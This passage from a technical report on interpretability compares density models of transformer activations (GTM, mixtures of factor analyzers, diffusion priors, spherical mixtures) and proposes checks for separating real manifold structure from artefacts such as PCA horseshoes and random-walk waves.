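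Researchers have fitted other density models to activations, and the results are indirect evidence about a GTM. These models allow for unequal noise, gaps between clusters or almost any shape, but none has a GTM's smooth map.

### Many regions, each with its own directions

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) covers the data with Gaussian regions, each of which spreads widely in a few directions of its own. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, were the first to fit one to language models, as far as they know. In region $k$, an activation $t$ is

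$$t = m_k + V_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $m_k$ is the centre of the region and $z$ is a short list of $R$ coordinates with a standard Gaussian distribution. The columns of $V_k$, called loadings, turn those coordinates into a displacement from the centre. The noise $\epsilon$ has a separate variance for each coordinate of the activation, and these variances form a diagonal matrix $\Psi$. The density of an activation is then

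$$p(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(t \mid m_k,\; V_kV_k^{\mathsf T} + \Psi\right)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of region $k$. A GTM is a special case with no loadings, equal weights, noise of $\Psi = I/\beta$ and centres that all come from one formula, $m_k = W\phi(x_k)$. The semi-linear GTM is closer to an MFA because it has loadings, but all its nodes share them.

Given a region, the best estimate of an activation's coordinates is

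$$\hat z = \left(I + V_k^{\mathsf T}\Psi^{-1}V_k\right)^{-1}V_k^{\mathsf T}\Psi^{-1}(t - m_k)$$

If a region has one loading of length $s$ and a noise variance of 1, the estimate recovers a fraction $s^2/(1+s^2)$ of any displacement along the loading. When the total variance in that direction is 25, $s^2 = 24$ and the estimate recovers 96%. An ordinary GTM would treat the whole displacement as noise unless its sheet ran in that direction.

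Sharing $\Psi$ between regions also reduces the problem caused by giving each GTM node its own noise level. If one region has twice the variance of another in 10 directions, their log densities at the centre differ by $5\ln 2$, or about 3.5 nats, compared with about 1,420 nats if it had twice the variance in all 4,096.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using layers about one-third and two-thirds of the way through each model. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region, and was trained on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. They used K-means clustering of 4 million activations to choose the starting centres, then gradient descent to raise the likelihood. Starting from random positions took 38,880 steps instead of 28,008 and gave a worse likelihood, with the centres closer together.

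The largest MFA for Llama has about 1.4 billion parameters. A GTM with 84 basis functions has only 344,000 weights for the same activations, because all its centres share those weights.

Each centre in an MFA is a separate set of parameters, and no grid determines which regions are neighbours. Rotating the axes within a region also leaves $V_kV_k^{\mathsf T}$ unchanged, so the first coordinate in one region need not correspond to the first coordinate in the next. To make a map, an analyst has to work out which regions are adjacent and then align their coordinates.

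### What the regions contain

Some regions are narrow and respond to a single word or pattern, such as "National", while others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. The loadings capture finer distinctions within a region. In the "National" region, one loading promotes words about sports leagues and another promotes words about committees and Congress.

GPT-5-mini labelled a sample of regions as broad or narrow after reading 25 high-likelihood excerpts for each. Its labels matched those of three human annotators on all 29 regions in a test set. The loadings were harder to label. When people sorted 58 of them by whether they tracked meaning or form, their agreement score averaged 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

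In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew as the number of regions increased, but in Llama most remained broad even with 32,000 regions. A GTM might therefore sort Gemma's activations largely by word and Llama's more by topic. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture, such as normalisation, may contribute to this contrast between the models.

They also tested whether nearby regions have related meanings, which matters for any smooth map. They used GPT-5-mini to compare each of 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs with the three regions whose centres were closest. It classed 61% as sharing a theme with at least one of the three, 36% with at least two and 20% with all three.

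These percentages give an average of 1.17 matching neighbours out of three, or 39%. If matches occurred independently at that rate, 77% of regions would have at least one and 6% would have three. The matches are therefore concentrated in some neighbourhoods, while many regions have no related region nearby. Some of these isolated regions may simply lack a clear theme, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to usually count no matches for such regions. The test covered only nearest neighbours, so it doesn't show how often randomly chosen regions would match.

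This is mixed evidence for using a GTM. A smooth sheet could fit a group of related regions, such as those for different emotions, but a sheet fitted to all the activations would often have to pass between unrelated topics.

### How much ten directions leave out

Shafran and colleagues tested how well the regions describe individual activations by reconstructing 10 million activations from Wikipedia, each from a centre and ten loadings. The squared error was about 23–33% lower than with the nearest K-means centre alone, so most of the scatter around the centres remained. A sheet with two latent dimensions would probably leave even more of the scatter to be modelled as noise.

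Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately in every setting, but in their own results the largest MFA had a lower error than the SAE at layer 18 of Gemma (4.477 against 4.595) and layer 8 of Llama (0.004 against 0.023). Even K-means did better than the SAE at the Llama layer, so the SAE may have been a poor match for those activations.

The MFA also gave explanations with fewer parts, because it describes an activation mainly as one centre plus one local displacement, whereas an SAE adds up many directions. Annotators and a language model judged whether each part made sense in context, using 50 activations per method. Weighted by size, 96% of the MFA's parts did, compared with 29% of the SAE's. However, the criteria differed. The published description of each SAE feature had to fit the text, while for the MFA's local displacement, the activation only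 had to share a concept with its nearest neighbours in the region.

### Whether the language model uses them

A region may be easy to name without affecting the language model's output. Shafran and colleagues therefore used a benchmark in which researchers look for the part of an activation that carries a particular fact and change it. If they have found the right part, the model's answer should change accordingly. In some tasks the fact is about a place, such as its continent, and in another it is the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

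On Gemma, the MFA scored 85.7% for continents, compared with 71.7% for an SAE and 84.2% for DAS, a strong method trained with labels. On multiple choice, it scored 80.2%, compared with 64.9% for the SAE and 92.0% for DAS. On Llama, the MFA scored 70.5% on multiple choice, which was again higher than the SAE but lower than PCA, at 74.3%.

The MFAs in these tests had at most 250 regions, and the researchers fitted them to the benchmark's own training examples. The SAE scores came from earlier work. Part of the MFA's advantage may therefore come from specialised training data.

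The researchers then repeated the Gemma tests using only the centres. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. A single factor analyser, which has loadings but only one region, scored 35% on multiple choice. Locating the correct answer's position therefore required both a region and the directions specific to it.

This is a reason for caution about GTMs, which describe activations only by their positions on a sheet of centres. A GTM might do well for a fact such as the continent, which the centres capture, but it would probably lose much of the information about the position of an answer unless the sheet happened to run along the right directions.

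In the steering tests, the researchers moved an activation $t$ part of the way towards a centre:

$$t' = (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\, m_k$$

Steering was tested at 15 strengths for each centre, and GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. On Gemma, the median combined score was roughly twice that of SAE steering. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

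The absolute scores were low. In a smaller test at layer 18 of Gemma, steering towards centres averaged 0.24 and SAE steering 0.195. Adding a multiple of the centre to the activation scored only 0.124, which suggests that the centre works as a point to move towards and not as a direction to add. Text produced with MFA steering was also less fluent on Gemma, at 0.84–0.90 compared with 0.97–1.00 for the SAE. MFAs and SAEs both performed worse than prompting and ReFT-r1, a steering method trained with labels.

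A separate comparison, *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), also supports the use of positions. It tested ten methods, including MFA, on six concepts with many possible values, such as animals and years. Flat subspaces with their own centres steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, mostly because of the centres. Curves fitted through average activations were competitive with the best methods but worked only for ordered concepts. No method consistently outperformed prompting. *MAxBench* used only one MFA region per concept, which may be too few for a concept that spreads over several.

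### Learning a density by removing noise

Luo and colleagues assumed much less about the shape of the data. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic activations, and called it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). Training begins by standardising each coordinate and mixing a real activation $h$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde h = (1-s)\,h + s\,\epsilon$$

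The noise level $s$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A neural network $u$ receives the mixture and the noise level, and training minimises

$$\left\lVert u(\tilde h, s) - (\epsilon - h)\right\rVert^2$$

The network can't know exactly which activation went into the mixture, so its best answer is an average over the possibilities. Substituting for $\epsilon$ gives $\epsilon - h = (\tilde h - h)/s$, so the ideal answer is

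$$u(\tilde h, s) = \frac{\tilde h - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \tilde h]}{s}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}[h \mid \tilde h]$ resembles the posterior mean in a GTM. If the data set were a finite list of activations, the weight of activation $h_i$ would be proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \tilde h - (1-s)h_i\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

This is a responsibility in which every data point acts as a node. The noise is Gaussian and equal in every direction, as in a GTM, but the researchers add it themselves and know its width, so it gives no information about how real activations scatter.

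Suppose activations are single numbers, either $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the mixture is 0.25 at a noise level of 0.5. The weights give a 73% probability that the original was 1, so the average original is 0.46 and the ideal answer is $(0.25 - 0.46)/0.5 = -0.42$. Reducing the noise level by 0.1 moves the mixture by $-0.1 \times -0.42$, to about 0.29. Starting from pure noise and repeating this step produces a new activation. Each step moves the mixture towards the values that remain plausible.

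Luo and colleagues trained networks with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on activations from Llama 1B, so the largest was bigger than the language model it described. Another, with 3.4 billion parameters, learned from Llama 8B. The longest run took 5.6 days on one A100 graphics processor. For Llama 1B, the training loss followed a power law in the amount of computation $C$:

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

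The 0.52 is an estimated floor, since no network can recover the noise perfectly. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 60 times as much computation ($2^{1/0.169}$). A run with 60 times the computation of the longest one would take about 11 months on the same processor.

This loss is not a likelihood, so an analyst can't compare it directly with a GTM's score. In principle, though, a density can be calculated by following an activation from $s=0$ to noise at $s=1$ and measuring how the flow expands or contracts space along the way:

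$$\ln p(h) = \ln \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tilde h_1 \mid 0, I\right) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot u(\tilde h_s, s)\,ds$$

Here $\tilde h_s$ is the point on the path at noise level $s$. The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot u$ adds up the network's rates of change in all 2,048 or 4,096 coordinates, so an exact value takes a lot of computation. The diffusion loss takes less, and Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss might flag unusual activations.

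The same formula explains why the GLP doesn't provide a map to look at. Each activation corresponds to a point in a space of Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions as the activation, so there is no small set of coordinates to plot.

Luo and colleagues tested how well single units in the GLP predict 113 yes-or-no properties of text, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. On Llama 8B, the best GLP units had an average score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for the best neurons in Llama itself and 0.76 for the best SAE features. Predictions from all the units together scored 0.94 for both the GLP and Llama's own neurons, so the GLP concentrates information about these properties in single units but doesn't make more of it available. The units detect individual properties well, but they don't show how one concept gradually changes into another.

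### How realistic the generated activations are

Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones by their Fréchet distance. For two groups with means $a$ and $b$ and covariance matrices $A$ and $B$, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d^2 = \lVert a-b\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(A + B - 2(AB)^{1/2}\right)$$

On Llama 1B, the score (lower is better) improved from 0.68 for the smallest GLP to 0.53 for the largest. SAE reconstructions scored 1.99, even though they start from real activations. Two sets of real activations compared with each other scored 0.22, the best score to expect from samples of this size. On Llama 8B, the GLP scored 5.93, the SAE 6.91 and real activations 2.60, so the GLP's score was much closer to the SAE's than to that of real activations.

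The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. A circle of radius $r$ has the same mean and covariance as a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of $r^2/2$ in each direction, so the distance between them is zero. Samples from a single Gaussian fitted to the real activations would score about as well as fresh real activations, even though they would contain no curves, clusters or sparse concepts. Real and generated activations also looked alike in the paper's plot of the first two principal components, but that plot omits thousands of dimensions.

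Putting the activations back into the language model is a more demanding test. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, removed the noise with the GLP, and had Llama continue from the result. Llama's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. If these losses are in nats, the usual unit, the average probability of the correct next token fell by about 5% with the GLP and 18% with the SAE. The GLP also transferred to the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, where the loss rose by 0.086.

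These activations were not generated from scratch, and a half-and-half mixture preserves a lot of information in high-variance directions. If the standardised data have variance $v$ along some direction, a linear formula can recover a share $v/(1+v)$ of that variance, which is 99% for $v = 100$. A comparison with a Gaussian denoiser would therefore show how much the network's flexibility adds. The result still suggests that the GLP preserves details that matter to Llama and that the SAE loses.

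### Cleaning up steered activations

The GLP can also repair an activation after steering. Luo and colleagues add the steering vector, mix the result half and half with noise, and use the GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. With more noise, the GLP can correct the activation more but is also more likely to undo the steering.

To control sentiment, they steered Llama along the difference between its average activations for two contrasting sets of text. Without the GLP, one steered continuation kept repeating "I was a very good student". With the GLP and stronger steering, the continuation was about a childhood fascination with a story. Across 1,000 prompts, the GLP improved the trade-off between sentiment and fluency for both positive and negative steering. The method helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, and GLPs trained with more compute gave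 better results.

The GLP also improved steering with 500 randomly chosen SAE features, making the text match the features' descriptions better at the same level of fluency. This suggests that some SAE features steer badly because the edit produces unnatural activations, even when the description is right. The text can still be hard to follow, however, as it was both with and without the GLP in examples of steering towards an "evil" persona, compared at a fluency of 34 out of 100.

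A repaired activation may still be one that no prompt could produce, even though Luo and colleagues describe the repair as moving activations back onto the manifold. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. The same is true of any method that draws from a continuous distribution, because there are only countably many prompts. A repaired activation is typical in the sense that it lies where real activations are common, and a GTM's density could at most show that an activation is typical in this sense.

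*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, applies the approach to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences.

### The directions of final states

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) separated the direction of an activation from its length in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*. They collected the residual stream at the last token of 1,024 passages in each of six models. They call its value after the last layer the passage's endpoint. At each earlier layer, they counted each passage's competitors, which are other passages' endpoints that lie closer to the passage's current activation than its own endpoint does.

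From the first layer onwards, an activation was closer to its own endpoint than to the average alternative. Many competitors remained, but their number generally fell as the activation moved through the network. This number depends on how the endpoints are distributed, so it can be used to test density models. Mudarisov and colleagues fitted five distributions to the endpoints' directions and used each one to predict the proportion of competitors for new passages.

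The simplest distribution spreads directions evenly over the whole sphere. The spherical cap spreads them evenly within a certain angle of a central direction. A von Mises–Fisher distribution is a single round cluster. A mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions has several such clusters, all with the same concentration in this study. The projected normal draws a point from a Gaussian and divides it by its length:

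$$g = \bar u + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \sqrt{\lambda_j - \sigma^2}\; a_j v_j + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad u = \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average direction, $v_j$ is one of $q$ principal directions with variance $\lambda_j$, and $a_j$ and $\epsilon$ are standard Gaussian noise. This is a single cloud that can be much wider in some directions than in others. All five models take their lengths from the real endpoints, independently of direction.

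An even spread fails badly in high dimensions. Suppose an activation has a cosine similarity of $a$ with its own endpoint, and the other endpoints point in random directions in $D$ dimensions. The expected proportion of competitors is then about

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(a\sqrt{D}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. In 4,096 dimensions, a similarity of 0.01 leaves about 26% of the alternatives as competitors, or 267 of 1,023. A similarity of 0.05 leaves fewer than one. Real endpoints share directions, so many can remain close to an activation that is already well aligned with its own.

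The researchers used separate documents for fitting and testing, and chose the number of clusters or principal directions without looking at the competitor counts. The table shows the typical factor by which each prediction was off. A factor of 1.00 is perfect, and 2.00 means the prediction was typically double or half the true proportion. The "real" column uses endpoints from other documents instead of a fitted distribution.

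| Model | Projected normal | Mixture | Von Mises–Fisher | Cap | Sphere | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1.08 | 1.22 | 2.13 | 2.39 | 3.44 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.31 | 1.57 | 2.69 | 2.32 | 19.0 | 1.26 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.27 | 1.26 | 2.23 | 1.85 | 81.3 | 1.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.38 | 1.53 | 4.39 | 3.74 | 45.4 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.08 |

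The projected normal had the lowest error of the fitted distributions in five of the six models, but its advantage over the mixture was clear only in Gemma-2B and the two Qwen models. In Mistral and Llama, the errors of the projected normal and the mixture differed only beyond the second decimal place. The single von Mises–Fisher distribution had a higher error than both in every model.

A single uneven cloud matched or beat mixtures of up to 64 round clusters. This suggests that unequal spread matters at least as much as having several centres for a GTM on the sphere, whose nodes would each have von Mises–Fisher noise. But the final fit had only about 800 endpoints per model, which limited the number of clusters, and some mixtures were still improving at 64.

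The test is also fairly coarse. It checks the average proportion of competitors at each layer, so a distribution could do well without having the right fine structure. When the researchers measured ordinary distance instead of angle, no distribution was consistently best, possibly because all five models assume that length and direction are independent. The endpoints also come from the last layer, whereas an analyst would usually fit a GTM to a middle layer.

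*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) fits von Mises–Fisher mixtures to the directions in which an SAE feature changes a model's later computation. It accepts a mixture only if every cluster has at least 10% of the weight and the cluster assignments are stable. Even then, a feature with several clusters of effects may not have several meanings.

### Four models side by side

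None of these studies fitted a GTM to the same activations, so we can't tell from their scores whether a smooth map would do better or worse. The resource requirements below are for activations with 4,096 dimensions, and those for the GTM also assume 400 nodes and 84 basis functions.

| | GTM | MFA | Diffusion model | Mixture on the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise model | Gaussian, equal in every direction and at every node | Gaussian, with ten directions of extra spread per region | No fixed shape; training adds Gaussian noise of known width | Equal in every direction around each cluster's centre |
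| Smoothness | One continuous sheet through all the centres | Flat within a region, no link between regions | Smooth path from noise to activation, but no sheet | No link between clusters |
| Latent coordinates | Usually two, shared by the whole map | A region and ten local coordinates | As many as the activation has | A cluster label only |
| Cost | 344,000 weights; about 1.6 million multiplications per activation in each round | Up to 1.4 billion parameters and about as many multiplications per activation | 3.4 billion parameters for Llama 8B; up to 5.6 days on one processor | About 260,000 parameters for 64 clusters |
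| Evidence | None on transformer activations; Bishop and colleagues tested it on 12-dimensional pipeline data | Shafran and colleagues: readable regions, better localisation than SAEs, usually better steering | Luo and colleagues: less damage to predictions than an SAE, more fluent steering | Mudarisov and colleagues: much better than one round cluster, clearly behind the projected normal in three of six models |

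## How would one fit a map to activations and tell structure from artefact?

Nobody has tested a recipe for fitting a GTM to activations, so the procedure below is a proposal. It combines the remedies for outliers, uneven noise and extra dimensions with practices from neuroscience and chemistry, where researchers have used similar maps for years. A GTM fits a smooth sheet to any data, including pure noise, so most of the work is checking whether the structure it shows is real.

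### A proposed procedure

1. Pick a concept, a layer and a set of texts in which the concept varies.
2. Store the activations, then drop the first token of each text and any other token with a massive activation.
3. Divide the texts into three groups, with about 60% for fitting, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for a final test.
4. Project the activations onto a smaller subspace, such as the leading principal components or the span of a group of SAE features. Use only the fitting texts to find it. With controlled prompts, this step may be unnecessary.
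5. Choose a few candidate latent shapes, usually a line, a ring and a two-dimensional sheet.
6. Fit each shape once from the PCA starting point and about ten times from random weights. Keep the fit with the highest likelihood, but save the others for comparison.
7. Repeat with different numbers of basis functions, widths and ridge penalties, and keep the settings that give the second group of texts the highest density.
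8. Score the chosen map once on the final group, next to its rivals.

The analyst should split the data into fitting and held-out sets by text, not by token, because tokens from one passage share a topic and style. If half of a passage is in the fitting set and the other half is held out, an overfitted map will still score well on the held-out half.

The analyst can use held-out likelihood to choose between grids, penalties and latent shapes, but not between layers or subspaces, because each has its own coordinates. To choose between layers or subspaces, the analyst can compare how much the GTM improves on a linear model in the same coordinates.

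In *Parallel Generative Topographic Mapping*, Lin, Baskin and colleagues (2020) mapped 1.8 million compounds from the public chemistry database ChEMBL, using 180 to 540 structural measurements for each. They judged each map by how well a compound's position predicted its activity against up to 712 biological targets. A map fitted to 5,000 random compounds, about 0.3% of the collection, reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.7 for roughly 440 targets, and larger samples brought no improvement. Maps fitted to 500 compounds also gave good predictions.

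An analyst could therefore try out settings on a few thousand activations. But if the concept under study appears in one token out of 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 tokens will include it at most half the time, so the analyst has to oversample tokens where it appears.

Lin and colleagues also warn about a shortcut for large data sets, fitting the map to one block of data until it converges and then moving on to the next. Reshuffling the data gave a completely different map. Adding up the totals from every batch before each M-step avoids this problem, because the order of the data doesn't affect the totals.

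### Arches and waves without structure

The PCA plot from which a GTM starts can itself be misleading. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, then used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA, to plot the members based on these disagreements. Each party formed an arch, or horseshoe.

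Their explanation needs only one variable per party, a member's place on a political spectrum. Suppose members sit at even intervals along a line of length 1, and the dissimilarity between two of them is $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. This measure is accurate for neighbours but levels off for distant pairs. Ten steps of 0.1 have dissimilarities that add up to 0.95, but the two ends of the line have a dissimilarity of only 0.63. No straight line can satisfy both, so the picture bends. For a position $x$ between 0 and 1, the first two coordinates are proportional to

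$$\sin\!\left(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\right)$$

apart from a constant shift, and plotting one against the other gives the arch. The order of the members along it is real, but the vertical axis is not a second political dimension. Activations invite the same mistake, because distances between vectors of fixed length also level off. If a two-dimensional GTM covered such an arch, its second coordinate could look like a newly discovered variable.

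Waves can appear even when the data come from a random walk. Suppose a point takes many random steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. The steps are then nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of the positions at times $s$ and $t$ is proportional to the number of steps they share, which is $\min(s,t)$ if time runs from 0 to 1. PCA looks for functions of time that satisfy

$$\int_0^1 \min(s,t)\,f(t)\,dt = \lambda f(s) + c$$

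where $c$ comes from subtracting the mean position. Differentiating twice with respect to $s$ gives $-f(s) = \lambda f''(s)$, whose solutions are waves. The slope must be zero at both ends, which leaves

$$f_k(s) = \cos(\pi k s), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The total variance in these units is 1/6, so component $k$ holds a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived these shares and curves and found that they closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

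In the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components hold 95% of the variance among 150 mean vectors. If each mean differed from the previous one by a random step, six components would still hold about 91%. The ripples and the small number of dimensions are therefore weak evidence of a special design, much weaker than the experiments in which editing the curve changed Haiku's line breaks.

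Formal tests may not help to tell structure from artefact. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few principal components can absorb nearly all the variation in drifting data that have no common factors, and that analysts who use standard criteria to count factors will then find a few. *The purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the random-walk warning to transformers. If a plot of activations from layer to layer looks like a random walk, the analyst has found no pattern in the processing.

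Phantom oscillations have a related cause. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a demonstration by Shinn that PCA produces oscillating components from smooth signals that are shifted copies of one another, even if no signal oscillates. For example, suppose that many features each respond in a single bump of width $w$, centred on different character counts. The similarity between the responses at counts $c$ and $c'$ is then roughly proportional to

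$$e^{-(c-c')^2/4w^2}$$

which depends only on the gap between them. As with the months of the year, a table of such similarities has waves as its eigenvectors. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, found the same link between PCA and waves in physical systems whose statistics are the same at every location.

PCA can't separate these cases because it uses only the covariance. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud, a set of several clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur, all of which have the same principal components.

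### Surrogates and rival models

A surrogate is an artificial data set that shares some properties of the real one but lacks the structure in question. The simplest choice is a Gaussian cloud with the same mean $\bar t$ and covariance $\Sigma$ as the activations:

$$t^* = \bar t + \Sigma^{1/2} z$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. This cloud contains no curves or clusters, but a GTM can still bend when fitted to it. A line that winds through a cloud passes closer to the points than a straight line does, so a one-dimensional GTM can beat one-dimensional probabilistic PCA on data with no curve in them. The analyst should measure the GTM's advantage on the real activations and on, say, 19 surrogates. If the activations were really Gaussian, their advantage would be the largest of the 20 only about one time in 20.

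That is a weak test, because sparse concepts make activations non-Gaussian even where there is no curve. For a stricter surrogate that preserves much of this sparsity, the analyst runs ICA and then shuffles each component's values separately across tokens. Each component keeps its own distribution but loses its dependence on the others. Points on a circle, for example, would scatter over a square.

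Mean vectors in a known order need a different surrogate. The analyst can take the steps between neighbouring means, flip the sign of each step at random and add them up again in order. If the resulting walks have arches and ripples like those of the curve through the real means, a random walk is enough to explain its shape.

Rival models test what the GTM's smooth sheet contributes. All of them need the same coordinates and the same held-out texts.

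| Rival | What it would mean if the rival did as well or better |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic PCA, with the best number of dimensions | A flat space is enough, and the bends may mean nothing |
| Mixture of round Gaussians with free centres | The data do not need a continuous sheet, and may form clusters |
| MFA | The directions of spread around each centre may matter more than a smooth path between centres |

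Sample size affects the comparison with a free mixture. When a well-specified model's $p$ parameters are estimated from a large sample of $N$ data points, estimation error lowers its held-out log likelihood by about $p/2N$ nats per point. In 64 dimensions, a mixture with 60 free centres has 3,840 coordinates to estimate, whereas a one-dimensional GTM with 60 nodes and 32 basis functions has 2,048 weights. With 5,000 independent activations, this loss is about 0.18 nats smaller for the GTM. With a million, the difference is less than 0.001 nats, and the free mixture will usually score higher because it can copy any arrangement of centres that the GTM can produce. A near tie on a large sample would therefore be a good result for the GTM.

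### Agreement between fits

A map should also stay much the same when the fit uses a different initialization or different data. The analyst can fit one map to each half of the fitting texts and place the same new tokens on both. The direction of a line and the starting point of a ring are arbitrary, so the analyst may need to flip or rotate one map before comparing positions. A square two-dimensional map may need a quarter turn or a reflection.

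If maps fitted from different starting points place tokens in different orders but have similar likelihoods, the data don't determine the map. Showing only the best run would hide this. Agreement between runs means the order isn't due to an unlucky start, but it could still be due to an arch artefact, which PCA will reproduce every time.

Within a single map, the gap between the posterior mean and mode helps reveal folds and seams, unless the GTM is overconfident. Plotting this gap against distance from the sheet would help separate ambiguous tokens from those that fit poorly anywhere on the map.

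### Moving along the curve

None of these checks shows that the language model uses the curve. For that, the analyst has to edit activations. If a token has latent position $x_0$, the edit

$$a' = a - y(x_0) + y(x_1)$$

moves it to position $x_1$ on the sheet and preserves its offset from the sheet. The straight-line rival is $a' = a + s\,[y(x_1) - y(x_0)]$, with $s$ rising from 0 to 1. Both paths end at the same activation, so only the points in between can tell them apart.

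Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and others about months, letters and ages. The researchers grouped the layer-28 activations by correct answer, averaged each group and drew a spline through the averages in 64 principal components. They drew a second curve through the model's average output distributions for the same answers.

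They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along each path and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve. For an output distribution $p$ and a point $q$ on that curve, the distance is

$$-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. The table shows this distance to the nearest point on the curve, accumulated along the path.

| Task | Along the fitted curve | Along a straight line |
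|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting paths resembled the fitted activation curve more than a straight line. For weekdays, $R^2$ was 0.77 for the curve and 0.42 for the line, but for ages it was only 0.47 and 0.24.

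A single straight line is a weak baseline. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes close to the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect natural outputs, and the line misses them. A chain of straight segments through the same averages would be a fairer test of smoothness, especially since the weekdays may be seven clusters. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, so some resemblance between activations and outputs is unsurprising.

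The curves also relied on labels, which a GTM would not have. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) needs neither labelled averages nor an advance choice between a ring and a line, though it still uses a schema of the task. The method reached the target answer on all four tasks of a similar benchmark, but its paths were more natural than those of competing methods only where there were few possible answers. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), steering along curves helped most where the activations were strongly curved, so the test will provide little evidence either way if a fitted sheet is nearly flat.

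### Precedents from biological neurons

Neuroscientists have recovered known variables from neural recordings without using labels. Their standard case is an animal's head direction, which some groups of neurons track. Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, adapted the GPLVM so that its latent positions could lie on a ring, a torus or a sphere. They fitted it to 29 neurons from a mouse's thalamus without giving it the head direction, and the latent angle correlated strongly with the true one. The log likelihood of held-out data was higher with a ring than with a line, by an average of 127 (standard error 30) across 10 splits of the recording.

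The ring also fit the fruit fly data best, though there the neurons themselves form a visible ring. In all 30 artificial data sets, drawn from three different shapes, the correct shape had the highest held-out likelihood. To compare some of the models, Jensen and colleagues inferred the latent positions from half the neurons and used them to predict the other half. An analyst could apply the same test to a GTM by rotating the activation space at random, inferring each position from half the coordinates and predicting the rest. Accurate predictions would show that the two halves share structure, although shared noise could also create some of it.

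Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, recovered an internal angle during REM sleep, when the head is still. They used it to train a decoder, which they then tested on waking recordings. One could test a map of activations in a similar way, by fitting it on prose and testing it on computer code.

The precedents have limits. An earlier study found a ring in the activity of head-direction neurons from six mice after reducing the data to three dimensions, but *Quantifying the distribution of feature values over data* notes that the study did not test whether similar structure existed in the original space. *Tracking the Fidelity of Internal Neural Representations with Error-In-Variables Regression* warns that unsupervised manifold models are hard to fit when data are limited or the manifold is complex. The mouse recordings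 also came from brain areas that specialise in head direction, whereas a residual stream mixes many concepts.

### Hiding the character count

The character-count curve offers a similar test for language models, because a program can compute the true count for every token. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers would first need an open model in which activations averaged by character count show such a curve. They would wrap prose at many widths, collect activations from an early layer, and fit a one-dimensional GTM without giving it the counts, using, for example, 60 nodes and 30 bumps.

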